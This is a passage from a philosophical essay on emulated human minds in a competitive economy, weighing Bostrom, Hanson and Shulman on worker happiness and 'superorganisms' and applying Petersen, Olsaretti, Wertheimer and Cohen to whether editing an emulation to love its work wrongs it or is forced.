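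Bostrom thinks this comparison misses the main point. An emulation's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so it would be hard to judge how it felt from its surroundings. An owner could make one worker miserable on a beautiful beach and another joyful in a bare room. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood produced the most work in each job, and they couldn't learn which mood that is from surveys of how people feel today. The survey figures also describe people's lives in general, not their hours at work, so they are an even weaker guide to a life that consists mostly of work.

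The surveys could support a more careful argument, that people are fairly happy because happiness helped their ancestors thrive, and that it might help emulations too. Bostrom replies that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified minds in virtual offices. He suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it signalled that a person was healthy, popular and confident of good fortune. If so, humans may be more cheerful than efficiency requires, and the surplus would last only as long as the signal was useful. His 2004 point about auditors applies here too, since an employer with a full inspection report on a worker would not need cheerfulness as a signal.

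Bostrom suggests that joyful workers may be more prone to flights of fancy, which employers might not want in most jobs. The most productive worker could be a sullen or anxious one who fixates on the task and fears mistakes. He imagines someone running on a steep treadmill, with more than 49 years until their next break, which will also be their death. But if "joyful eagerness" turned out to be the best state for most jobs, life in an emulation economy could be close to paradise. He says that nobody knows which is true, and that it would be wise to keep some means of intervening if things went badly. Even if workers were always content, he thinks the outcome might still be morally objectionable on other grounds.

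Hanson can be more confident than Bostrom because he assumes that early emulations allow only limited tweaks, so evidence about today's productive workers stays relevant. Bostrom can't rely on that evidence because he assumes that mood is easy to change.

Who controls an emulation's mind would also matter to its happiness, most of all in jobs where mood made little difference to the work. If joy neither raised nor lowered output, an emulation that controlled its own settings would choose joy, since it would lose no income by doing so, whereas an owner would have no financial reason to care either way. If joy did reduce output, an emulation at subsistence could not afford to lose much income to it, whoever was in charge.

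Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* had a similar disagreement about comfort. One argued that emulations that cared about pleasant surroundings would lose to others that were completely indifferent to them and gave all their attention to the job. Another answered that surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting. That is a fair point about the surroundings, but it doesn't explain why anyone would preserve the capacity to enjoy them if removing it freed even a little attention for work.

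In the longer term, Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might disappear. Artificial intelligence could replace emulations, or repeated modification could make emulations less like brains. A motivation system without feelings might also work better.

### Carl Shulman's superorganisms

Bostrom says little about which minds would win in the early years of an emulation economy. Shulman argues that the winners would be what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. They would resemble colonies of social insects, except that each member would be as intelligent as a person.

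Shulman's method of copying workers at peak alertness requires deleting each copy after a short task, and members of such a group would not resist this. He puts more weight on what the group could learn. It could teach a skill to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest to free the hardware. These training experiments could raise output with each round, whereas working from peak alertness raises it only once.

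A superorganism could also trust its members, because it could test a saved mind's loyalty exhaustively and then run copies too briefly for their values to drift. It could profit from its discoveries without relying on the courts. If an emulation with a valuable improvement copied itself without limit, wages would fall to subsistence and the gain would disappear, but members with shared values could agree to limit their copying.

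Few people today would die so that a colleague could start the next task fresh, but Shulman thinks enough of them might accept it. Some agree with Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not strict identity, and they might see deletion as mere forgetting, as Hanson predicts emulations would. In a 2009 PhilPapers survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that this is only indirect evidence, because the teleporter creates a successor and not copies who exist alongside one another. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if another copy could take over their projects.

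Devotion could also come from self-interest. An emulation about to make two copies might care equally about both and about nobody else. It would then want each copy to care about the other, so it would have a motive to edit or train them to do so.

Competition would then price out ordinary emulations. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns 1 unit an hour, which just pays for its hardware, and a superorganism gets a fifth more work from the same machine. If the price of the work stays fixed, the superorganism can profitably add members until hardware rents for 1.2 units an hour. The ordinary emulation still earns 1, so it can't pay its rent without savings or a patron, even though nobody has attacked it or taken its property. If it can't pay, it stops running.

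Shulman expects the same pressure to act on countries. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that banned superorganisms could soon fall far behind one that allowed them, and might also be in military danger. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke a retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would see that as a catastrophe, but superorganisms could regard it as little different from everyday deletion and replace their losses with hardware built from the spoils.

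A willingness to accept deletion is not in itself the loss that Bostrom fears, because a superorganism could still value music and friendship and pay for them with the profits it made by limiting its own numbers. Competition between superorganisms is the more serious threat, since one that got slightly ahead could expand enormously and one that fell behind might drop below subsistence. Shulman argues that they would be under great pressure to try mental changes that raised output but risked insanity or altered values.

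A group might accept that risk because the edit can still raise its average output. If an edit makes a copy 10% more productive but drives one copy in twenty mad, and the group can detect and delete the failures at once, average output rises by 4.5%. When every group is close to subsistence, one that refuses the edit on principle may not survive competition with rivals that use it. Changes in values are harder to catch, because an edited worker may still perform perfectly. If each of a hundred successive edits carried an independent 1% chance of destroying a lineage's sense of humour, only about 37% of lineages would keep one. The rest would lose it without anyone choosing that result, and possibly even though humour had never lowered their output. Shulman nevertheless thinks that loyal copies could also help enforce agreements, which would make such competition easier to control.

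### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that coordination brings large gains but doubts that they require shared values. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty within a body, a team or a firm, but much less across a species or a nation. He infers that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. A mind's values may be spread through its skills and habits, so copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things. He thinks groups might grow somewhat larger than they are now, but sees no reason to expect them to take over a civilisation.

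He also thinks Shulman's methods for keeping copies loyal would make them less capable workers. If all workers are brief copies of one central emulation, they may lose what they learn in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge their experience into a single mind. The version that is best on average may also be worse than a specialist at every particular task. Evolution has already shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so selecting minds for extreme devotion might reduce their mental agility.

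Hanson proposes property rights, contracts and trade instead of devotion. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and nobody had to make them love a superorganism. An emulation could agree before it was copied that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would select for minds that accept such terms peacefully, but he thinks it would require much less selection than total loyalty.

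Hanson has the better argument about scale, because none of the productivity gains Shulman describes requires a group the size of a civilisation. But Shulman's main economic claim is that superorganisms "of one sort or another" would dominate the market, and many groups of moderate size would fit that description. Hanson adds at the end of his post that a whole occupation might consist of copies of one intensively trained emulation, who would find it easier to agree on values, and such an occupation would already be close to a small superorganism.

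Hanson's comparison with firms and species is also weaker for short-lived copies. Firms struggle to maintain shared values partly because their members have different histories and keep changing. A group that replaces its workers from the same saved state every hour avoids most of this. Shulman also allows for new snapshots after a copy has learned a task, so a superorganism could keep a stock of specialists. But the longer each line of specialists develops, the more Hanson's worry about diverging values applies.

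Hanson and Shulman disagree about whether the copies would be devoted to a group or would merely keep a bargain, but this matters less than it seems to whether leisure and play survive. Under Hanson's contracts, too, a copy ends when it cannot pay, and competition still favours minds that accept this calmly. Shulman's argument about risky edits needs only competition near subsistence and large rewards for small gains in output. Hanson accepts the first condition. He also remarks that extreme loyalty might dull the mind, which would be a reason for employers to avoid edits that reduce output, but not edits that raise output and sacrifice something else.

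## The case that a mind made to love its work is not wronged

Bostrom and Shulman worry that competition could fill the future with minds that have no interest in play or friendship. But a mind that never had those interests would not miss them, and Steve Petersen (2007) argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* that making such a mind need not wrong it. He writes about artificial people, who might be robots or organisms grown from custom-built DNA, rather than emulations. He assumes that these people matter morally as much as humans do, and he accepts that slavery is wrong. But slaves work against their will, and he thinks engineers could design a person who wants to do work that humans find tedious. His usual example is a person who loves doing laundry.

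### Petersen's argument

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order. One button produces an ordinary baby from two people's DNA. Others produce a person who craves mathematics as most people crave food, a person who most enjoys making others happy, and a person who takes great joy in clean, folded clothes. He asks which buttons it would be wrong to push, and why. He doesn't think pushing a button can be wrong just because the person it makes was designed. Natural selection might one day produce humans born craving mathematics, and it would be odd to call them less free than we are. The machine could build an exact duplicate of one of them, and he sees no reason to call the duplicate less free than the original.

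He does not set out his case as a list of premises, but his two papers support this version:

1. A life goes well for the person living it if it satisfies that person's deepest desires, and if the person would still endorse those desires after thinking them over.
2. A person who loves laundry and has plenty of it to do can have such a life.
3. The maker overrode nobody's wishes, because the worker did not exist before its desires did.
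4. The worker could not have had a better life with different desires, because a maker who chose different desires would have made somebody else.
5. Nobody owns the worker, and it may leave if it changes its mind.
6. Making and employing a person wrongs that person only if it gives them a bad life, makes them worse off than they would have been, or forces them to act against their will.

If all six premises are true, the worker has no complaint against its maker or its employer. The fourth is an instance of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Petersen illustrates it with Rumpelstiltskin. The miller's daughter promises away her firstborn, but without the promise she would not have married the king, and that child would never have been born. If the child is glad to be alive, the promise seems to have hurt nobody. Petersen admits that this is hard to believe, which is a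 reason to doubt the sixth premise.

Even if the worker has no complaint, creating it could still be wrong. Petersen accepts that an act can be wrong without harming anyone, if it produces less well-being than an alternative. Someone who can create only one being perhaps ought to create a sculptor rather than a launderer. But he sees nothing wrong with creating both, since the launderer is then an extra worthwhile life. If it were wrong to add any life that was less than the best, he says, we would have to prevent the birth of animals.

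This defence is weaker in an emulation economy, where minds compete for hardware. A new copy that loves accounts bids up the rent of computing and may price out a mind that loves sculpture. The choice is then closer to pushing one button than to pushing both. The copy still has no complaint, but its maker loses one of the best reasons to think that making it was harmless.

### Is it a good enough life?

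John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and a person who does laundry all day may look like the satisfied fool. Mill counts one pleasure as higher than another if people who have tried both prefer it. Petersen replies that the launderer might try both Shakespeare and laundry and prefer laundry. He adds that a person could enjoy both kinds of pleasure, perhaps listening to Mahler after a long session of washing.

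Petersen spends most of his 2007 paper answering a different objection, which is that if engineers may design robots to enjoy menial work, they may also design humans that way, like the low-caste workers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Most people find that repulsive. He argues that each of the main ethical theories either fails to explain why designing such humans is wrong or explains it in a way that does not apply to robots. For instance, a follower of Aristotle can say that humans flourish in a particular way by nature, and that engineering a human to want something else prevents that flourishing. Robots have no such nature, so a laundry robot might flourish by doing laundry.

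This reply does not cover emulations, which are copies of human minds. If humans need friendship to flourish, an emulation that cares only about accounting is missing something, however contented it is. To defend editing an emulation this way, Petersen would have to reject the Aristotelian view altogether, whereas for robots he only has to show that the view does not apply to them.

### The maker's character and the worker's self-respect

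Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, calls Petersen's case that such servants come to no harm "quite convincing". He still thinks building them may well be immoral, and cites his own earlier objection that their designers show the vice of manipulativeness because they are too ready to decide how somebody else will live. This can be a fault in the designers even if the servant has a good life, much as a parent can have a bad motive for having a child without injuring the child. Chomanski does not conclude that the law should ban the practice, except perhaps for extremely servile minds.

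The objection does not challenge any of Petersen's six premises, since it concerns the maker and not the worker. Petersen could also reply that a maker has to give a new person *some* desires, so some steering is unavoidable. That is a reasonable defence for someone who builds a robot from nothing, but not for someone who edits an emulation, because an unedited copy already has a full set of desires. An emulation that edits itself is steering its own life, so the charge of manipulativeness would then apply to a lender who demanded the edit.

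Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think a happy servant's outlook can still be defective. They propose that any artificial mind with human-level moral standing should appreciate its own worth and have time and opportunity to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

Their clearest example of missing self-respect is a talking cow in a restaurant that wants to be eaten and takes offence when a diner orders salad. Its mind entitles it to be treated as the diners' equal, yet it values its life less than their meal. They think the same fault probably affects Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He adopts the owner's politics and tastes, and must have circular preferences if the owner does, without seeing that he is the owner's moral equal. Petersen could answer that loving a task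 is different from deferring to a master. A launderer who loves laundry could still think herself anyone's equal and turn away a rude customer, and an accountant who loves accounts could still bargain hard over her fee.

That answer works less well for the short-lived copies that Hanson and Shulman describe. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that dying for a great cause can be admirable, but they object to designing a mind that would gladly die to test the temperature of a can of soda. A copy that ends after two hours of bookkeeping, to save a firm the cost of running it overnight, seems closer to the soda case. Hanson expects emulations to see such an ending as mere forgetting, and if they did, they might disagree.

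Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss freedom by comparing two imaginary conscious space probes. Sun Probe wakes up in orbit wanting only to dive into the Sun and send back data, and it dies ecstatically three days later. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and becomes a solar scientist. It eventually makes the same dive for the same reasons. By then the two may be identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own. They also argue that a maker who gives a mind the power to question its values but no chance to use it fails to respect that power.

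Petersen's duplicate argument supports the opposite view, because it implies that a mind's origin makes no difference to its freedom. I doubt that intuitions about duplicates can settle this, but the second complaint does not depend on them. Petersen himself thinks that a person must be able to reflect on desires and reject them. He says the launderer could give up laundry as Gandhi could give up food, and that it would then be wrong to force her to continue. Very few people starve themselves on principle, so a worker with this much freedom would almost never leave.

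Copying an unedited workaholic comes much closer to meeting Schwitzgebel and Garza's requirement than editing does. The copy remembers a childhood, other jobs and years of choosing work over leisure, so it resembles Second Probe. An employer could try to give an edited mind something similar by letting it live freely for a few years before copying it. The cost would be trivial when spread over a million copies. But those years would be a real opportunity only if the mind still found other ways of living attractive after the edit.

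In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales argues that designing willing servants violates their autonomy. He focuses on "mere servants", who have no desires unrelated to their service, but he thinks that even a mind designed to promote the good would have impaired autonomy. If he is right, designs much less extreme than the laundry button also impair autonomy. An emulation begins with a human's range of desires, so one edit would rarely turn it into a mere servant, although a long series of edits might.

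In a later draft, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can count on a self-respecting person to serve other people's goals when they conflict with the person's own interests. Petersen could answer that a worker who loves the job has no conflicting interests, but that is true only while there is work to do. If laundry became unnecessary, Petersen says, we would owe the launderer some needlessly dirty clothes. An emulated accountant whose work ran out would likewise need useless ledgers, and a firm competing at subsistence wages could hardly afford those on top of her hardware. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that makers probably owe extra duties to the minds they create. On that view, whoever made the accountant need ledgers should also pay for them.

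### When the mind already exists

Petersen restricts his defence to people designed from scratch. He thinks it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that the person would have rejected. Most edits that make emulated workers love work would alter a mind that already has a life, so his defence would not cover them.

An emulated accountant might work 12 hours a day and spend four with her friends. After an edit, she works 16 hours, enjoys them all and no longer wants to see her friends. With hardware at 1 unit an hour, as before, this cuts her break-even wage from 2 units to 1.5. She may now be very happy, and perhaps nobody forces her to work, so those parts of Petersen's argument still hold. The premises about non-existence fail, because she already had wishes before the edit, and without it the same person would have gone on seeing her friends.

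The edit would be worse if it changed her so much that she became a new person, because it would then have ended one accountant and given her hardware to another.

Chomanski makes a similar distinction using the example of a professor who wants a gifted student to become a philosopher. In one version, the professor gives her slanted career advice. In another, he slips a mind-control pill into her water. In a third, he meets her as a first-year student with no career preferences and gradually instils a love of philosophy. Chomanski thinks all three are wrong but the pill is the worst, because it overrides capacities she developed independently of the professor. Chomanski adds that even a hidden pill that improved her reasoning would be worse than the slanted advice.

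If the accountant had not agreed to an edit that removed her wish to see her friends, the edit would be like the mind-control pill. An edit that only made her enjoy spreadsheets she had been indifferent to would be more like the third case. The difference is one of degree, since a new passion can crowd out friends by taking up her time.

If an emulated worker agrees to the edit beforehand, she cannot complain that it overrode her wishes. Approval she expresses afterward does not remove that complaint, because the edit itself may have produced it. Even prior agreement might count for little if she would otherwise have lost the hardware she runs on, and it does not show that the edit was good for her. Petersen says separately that it is wrong to engineer an existing person into a less fulfilling life than that person would have had.

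The accountant's friends lose something too. Petersen considers the view that creating a person can only be bad for people who exist either way, such as parents who care how their child turns out. He doubts that a robot would have anyone like that, but the accountant has her friends. Still, they have no right to her affection, and she could have dropped them without any edit.

Copying creates an intermediate case. Suppose the accountant keeps her life and her friends, and a technician edits a copy of her before it first runs. The copy wakes up remembering those friends and not wanting to see them. If a stored file is not yet a person, the technician has overridden nobody's wishes and Petersen's premises hold. He argues similarly that a robot body that engineers could program in either of two ways is not itself a person whom the worse program would harm. But the accountant's file, unlike a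 blank body, contains all her attachments, and running it unedited would carry on her life. I therefore think the technician needs her agreement, and she should give it only if she is willing to wake up as the edited copy.

### Paid, free to leave, or merely content?

Even Petersen's own view requires more than contentment for a worker not to be wronged. If contentment were enough, a hidden edit would be acceptable whenever it made the worker content. He also says that nobody may own the worker and that the worker is free to leave.

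He does not require pay. In his 2007 paper he asks whether artificial people could do unpaid labour, and a launderer who wants only to do laundry has little use for money. The accountant, however, needs money to leave. At her break-even wage of 1.5 units an hour she can save nothing, so if she came to miss her friends and stopped work, she could not pay to run the next day. At 1.6 units an hour she could save 1.6 units a day, and would need 450 days to save for a month off. Her freedom to leave therefore depends on a wage above break-even, or on a clan or government that would keep her running.

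An employer might readily give an accountant edited to love accounts the freedom to quit, because she will hardly ever use it. An unedited worker who tires of the job can protect herself by quitting, but the edit removes most of the accountant's reasons to quit. Her main protection therefore has to be the power to refuse the edit while she still wants to see her friends.

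## The case that competition forces the edit

Being able to refuse an edit is worth little to an accountant who will lose her hardware if she refuses. A critic of the emulation economy could therefore accept Petersen's defence of happy servants and still object that competition forces minds to become them. Whether it does depends on what makes a choice forced, which philosophers disagree about. Four cases help show where they differ. Hardware again costs 1 unit an hour, and the edit lets an accountant work 16 hours a day instead of 12 and enjoy every hour.

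- The curious accountant owns shares that pay 24 units a day, enough to keep her running without work. She takes the edit because she wonders what it is like to love audits.
- The accountant facing eviction owns no shares. Edited rivals have pushed the fee down from 2 units an hour to 1.5, so she earns 18 units a day and owes 24. Her savings of 180 units will last thirty days, after which the firm that rents her the hardware will stop running her. She takes the edit.
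- The borrower can pay her own way but would like a second copy of herself to exist. The only lender she can find will pay for the copy if a technician edits it before it first runs. She agrees.
- In the unedited population, nobody alters any mind. Some accountants like working 16 hours a day and make many copies of themselves. The others dislike the idea and make none.

### Rightful competition

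The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that a choice can be voluntary even when every other option is terrible, depending on why the options are so poor. The choice is voluntary if nature limits them, as when a person who would rather fly has to walk. It is also voluntary if other people limit them, as long as those people acted within their rights.

Nozick imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and all rank the other sex in the same order. The two favourites marry each other, then the next two, down to the last pair, who can only marry each other or stay single. These last two would each have preferred any of the other twenty-five, but Nozick says they marry voluntarily because everyone above them was entitled to choose as they did. He reasons the same way about a worker who must take a job or starve.

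The first accountant to edit herself might do it out of curiosity, and the second to earn a little more. Each edit would add to the supply of accounting and lower the fee, until the last unedited accountant could not pay for her hardware and edited herself too. For Nozick, her edit is as voluntary as the first, provided that nobody stole or cheated. That condition might not hold. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. If stolen copies had driven down the fee, other people's wrongs would have narrowed the accountant's options, and Nozick would have to call her edit involuntary.

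### No acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that libertarians like Nozick confuse freedom with voluntariness. According to Iwao Hirose's review, also titled *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, they reason that an employer who acts within his rights does not infringe the worker's rights, and so does not make the worker unfree, and that the worker therefore takes the job voluntarily. Olsaretti denies that the worker's choice is voluntary just because the employer has not made him unfree.

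Two of her examples, which Colburn (2008) recounts in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, show why. Daisy is free to leave her city, but she stays involuntarily because it is surrounded by desert and she would die on the journey. Wendy is not free to leave hers, because it is surrounded by a fence she cannot cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there and would stay anyway.

On Olsaretti's definition, a choice is involuntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. Whether an alternative is unacceptable is an objective matter. Going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, but going without champagne is not, even for someone who thinks it is the only acceptable drink. As Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, a person who would have taken the same job with good alternatives takes it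 voluntarily, even if her only actual alternative is starvation.

If being switched off is as bad for an emulation as death is for a human, the accountant facing eviction edits herself involuntarily. The curious accountant acts voluntarily, and so does the borrower who accepts the lender's terms, since she could refuse the loan and carry on as before. An accountant who would only be poorer without the edit is not forced either, at least on Colburn's version of the theory. He counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would mean a serious personal loss that nobody could reasonably expect her to bear.

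Eviction may not always be such a loss. The firm could store the accountant's file cheaply, and a pause of a few months might be acceptable if someone was likely to pay to restart her. If nobody ever would, storage is hard to distinguish from death. Emulations might see the end of a copy as mere forgetting, as Hanson expects, but Olsaretti's standard is objective, so someone would still have to decide whether they were right.

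Whether competition forces the accountant's edit also depends on what the accountant believes. Colburn describes a bank manager who opens a safe at gunpoint without knowing that the gun is empty. She acts involuntarily, although she could safely have refused. A clan could likewise force its members to edit themselves by spreading false reports of falling fees.

Timing is a harder problem for the theory. Colburn says a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because one more drink would probably not kill him. By the same reasoning, the accountant acts voluntarily if she edits herself while she still has thirty days of savings, but involuntarily if she waits until the last day. It seems wrong that planning ahead should make her choice freer. But the comparison is imperfect, because the drinker faces his choice again every evening and the accountant needs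 to edit herself only once.

*The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) concludes from cases like these that people need an acceptable way to refuse a trade, and that in a modern economy a basic income is the most effective way to provide one. Its opening example is Milo Minderbinder, the mess officer in Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*, who charges soldiers their entire pay for food when their only alternative is to starve. A guaranteed 24 units a day would put the accountant facing eviction in the same position as the curious one. But as Bostrom warned, such a guarantee would be hard to maintain if emulations could copy themselves without limit.

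### Threats and offers

*Payment in challenge studies*, an article about paying volunteers in infection research, summarises the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion. One person's proposal to another is coercive if it would leave the other person worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying.

Whether someone is "worse off" depends on the baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* lists three for a mugging: what the victim expects, wants or has a right to keep. Wertheimer's best-known baseline is the moral one, based on rights, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* says he accepts several baselines for different purposes. By the moral baseline, a mugger who demands money makes a threat because the money belongs to the victim, while a collector who asks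 a very high price for a rare book does not, because the buyer never had a right to the book, however badly they want it.

By this test, the lender is making the borrower an offer. She has no right to the lender's money, and if she refuses, she loses nothing that was hers. *Good reasons to vaccinate* argues more generally that adding an option is not coercive if it leaves the existing situation unchanged. The lender would be making a threat if it had already promised to fund an unedited copy and then demanded the edit.

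Whether the accountant facing eviction is coerced depends on whether emulations have a right to keep running. The firm's notice would be a threat if the law guaranteed hardware to every emulation, but not if she is an ordinary tenant who cannot pay the rent, because then the firm takes away nothing she is entitled to. Under Wertheimer's test, much of the argument is therefore about property and welfare rights rather than coercion. Her rivals do not threaten her in either case, because they propose nothing to her.

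The lender's case becomes harder if the borrower needs the loan to survive. Olsaretti discusses a guide who finds someone lost in a desert and will lead him out only if he agrees to work for the guide for ten years at subsistence wages. She thinks this is unjust because the guide sets the terms so that the traveller is forced to accept them. Bornschein replies that the traveller has no alternative because he is lost, and that the guide did not cause this.

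The fee for accounting affects how closely the lender resembles the guide. At 1.5 units an hour, an unedited worker earns 18 units a day and costs 24, so no lender could recover its money without the edit. At 2.5 units, an unedited worker earns 30 and leaves a surplus of 6, while an edited one earns 40 and leaves 16. A lender that turned down a surplus of 6 to get 16 would be choosing harsh terms it could afford to relax. If competition pushed pay towards the cost of hardware, as Hanson and Shulman expect, fewer lenders would have that choice.

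### The locked room

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, argued in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983) that workers may be free individually but not collectively. He imagines ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then close for good. Until someone takes the key, each person is free to leave, but only if the others don't, so at least nine must stay whatever they do.

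Cohen thought that wage workers were in a similar position. A worker could escape wage labour by opening a small business, for example, and there were more such openings than people trying to take them, but not nearly enough for everyone. Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, describes the result as two senses of the claim that workers are forced to sell their labour. It can be false of each worker and true of workers as a group. George Brenkert challenged Cohen's argument that the spare openings leave each worker free to escape, and Cohen (1985) defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*

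Suppose that 10,000 accountants face eviction, and that 50 clients will each pay 2 units an hour to employ one unedited accountant full-time. If only 30 accountants look for these jobs, 20 remain open. Any one of the other accountants could take one and avoid the edit, but the group as a whole has no such escape, because at least 9,950 must edit themselves, find other work or stop running. Cohen's premise that openings outnumber the people seeking them is weaker here than in his own setting, because a person threatened with eviction has strong reason to apply. Once the jobs are filled, the remaining accountants lose even their individual freedom.

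The table gives the verdict that follows from each account, assuming that nobody has stolen copies or broken a promise, that eviction is as bad as death, and that the borrower can live without the loan.

| Case | Nozick | Olsaretti | Wertheimer | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious, with a secure income | Voluntary | Voluntary | No coercion | All can refuse |
| Facing eviction | Voluntary | Involuntary | No coercion, unless she has a right to keep running | One may escape, but all cannot |
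| Lender funds only edited copies | Voluntary | Voluntary | An offer | All can refuse, but they get no copy |
| Unedited population | No forced choice | No forced choice | No coercion | All can refuse to copy themselves, but the unwilling cannot keep their share |

### How a population can change without force

In the unedited population, every accountant does what she prefers. But fast copying could soon turn a few accountants who love 16-hour days into the majority. After a few years, almost every accountant would love those hours, as if someone had edited the whole profession.

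People unwilling to change need not suffer in the meantime if they own enough assets. Hanson argues that those with a broad share of the economy's assets could stop working and still grow richer as copies multiplied. Those who declined to copy themselves would leave what he calls "a rich but marginalized lineage". If they lived on wages instead, they would face eviction as the fee fell, like the accountants. How much people are forced to change therefore depends heavily on who owns the hardware and shares when copying begins.

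Cohen's locked room only partly fits the version in which the unwilling are rich. His prisoners could not all leave even if they all wanted to, whereas the unwilling accountants could spend their wealth on more copies but don't want to. They still cannot preserve their share of the profession by refusing, because that share depends on how many copies other people make.

Each accountant chose her own part in the change, but that doesn't mean the society chose the result. An accountant who agreed to make copies of herself did not thereby agree to a profession in which hardly anyone wants an evening off, and she may regret that result as much as anyone. Nobody forced the result on the society either, since it could come about without anyone intending it. A critic who objects mainly to forcing minds to change has no complaint about this case, but one who objects to losing minds that value leisure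 has the same complaint as if someone had edited them all.

### Work under scarcity

Olsaretti's verdict on the accountant facing eviction may apply too widely. Farmers have always had to work or go hungry, and most people today would eventually lose their homes if they stopped working. If this makes work involuntary, then much of the work people have ever done was involuntary, and emulations would have no special complaint. Nozick asks whether someone who must work to survive on a desert island works involuntarily. It would be odd to say so when nobody else is there.

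*Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* considers a patient with a serious disease and no existing treatment, who accepts unwelcome conditions because a trial is her only chance of care. It argues that such a choice can still be voluntary, since practically every voluntary agreement comes with conditions. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* likewise says that every choice is limited, and adds that an option someone has taken must have been acceptable. That does not answer Olsaretti, whose test concerns the options the person turned down. A worker might find the edit acceptable and eviction unacceptable.

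Part of the dispute comes from two uses of "voluntary". It can mean that a person deliberated and acted on purpose, or that she must bear the costs of what she chose. Colburn discusses an example that T. M. Scanlon takes from Aristotle, in which sailors throw their cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm. They act on purpose, but nobody blames them for the loss. Olsaretti (2008) says in her reply to Colburn, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, that her account is about who should bear the costs. The accountant agreed to the edit on purpose, so the technician did not assault her. But if she later needed expensive help to recover her old interests, her clan or government could not refuse it on the ground that she had chosen to lose them.

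Calling the edit forced is not a good reason to ban it. A better remedy is to give emulations another acceptable option. Bornschein argues that if courts refused to enforce any contract that very poor people sign because they have no acceptable alternative, those people would find it much harder to escape poverty. He cites development economists who trace high interest rates in poor countries partly to weak enforcement of contracts. If courts cancelled the debts of emulations who borrowed to pay for an edit, lenders would stop lending, and the accountant, unable to buy the edit, would lose her hardware instead of her evenings.

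### Changing what the worker wants

The comparison with ordinary work misses an important difference, because the edit changes the accountant's wishes as well as her hours. A farmer who ploughs because he must eat can still wish he were resting.

Suppose the worker could also survive without the edit by working 16 hours a day, though she would hate it. She earns 24 units a day either way, but the edit spares her the misery. If she has to work those hours anyway, it seems kinder to let her enjoy them.

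But an edit can outlast the shortage that led to it. If the fee later rose to 2.4 units an hour, the unedited accountant could cover her costs in ten hours and spend the rest of the day with her friends. The edited accountant would keep working 16 hours because she wanted to, earning 14.4 units a day more than she needed. Her extra work would also help keep the fee down for everyone else.

The edit also changes the answer to Olsaretti's question. Before it, the accountant would have kept to 12 hours if she had an acceptable alternative. Afterwards she would work 16 hours even with a secure income, so by the same test her daily work is voluntary, although her edit was not. An inspector who interviewed only edited workers might find nobody working against their will. The inspector would have to ask what alternatives they had when they agreed to the edit to learn whether competition forced them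 into it. Whether their later satisfaction shows that the edit was good for them is a separate question.

The nearest human parallels come from criminal justice. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* examines offers of methadone treatment to offenders in return for shorter prison terms. It quotes William Green, who objected to a similar offer of "chemical castration" to sexual offenders on the grounds that losing one's liberty is so serious a deprivation that a convict cannot choose freely. One possible reply, based on Wertheimer's test, is that an offender with no right to early release is being offered something extra.

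These treatments target desires that have led to crime, and many people with an addiction would be glad to lose their cravings. The accountant's wish to see her friends harms nobody, and she values it. If pressure makes a prisoner's consent to losing a craving doubtful, it makes the accountant's consent to losing interest in her friends at least as doubtful.

Ordinary jobs change people's desires too. A graduate who joins a law firm for the salary may come to love the work and drift away from old friends, and few people would say the firm had violated her. But she changes slowly, and for much of that time she still misses her friends enough to reconsider. A permanent edit removes the chance to reconsider all at once. An edit that wore off every month unless the accountant renewed it would be much closer to an ordinary job, because she could decide again with her old desires and, if the fee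 had recovered, go back to her friends.

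## Whether satisfaction after the edit shows that it was good for the worker

A translator runs on hardware that costs 1 unit an hour, or 168 units a week. She works twelve hours a day for six days and spends the seventh sailing with friends. At a fee of 2.4 units an hour, she earns 172.8 a week, enough to pay her bills. Then rivals push the fee down to 2.1, and six days of work bring in only 151.2. Working the seventh day would raise that to 176.4, but she would hate giving up her day off. She has a technician remove her wish for days off. A month later, she says she has never been happier and would not go back.

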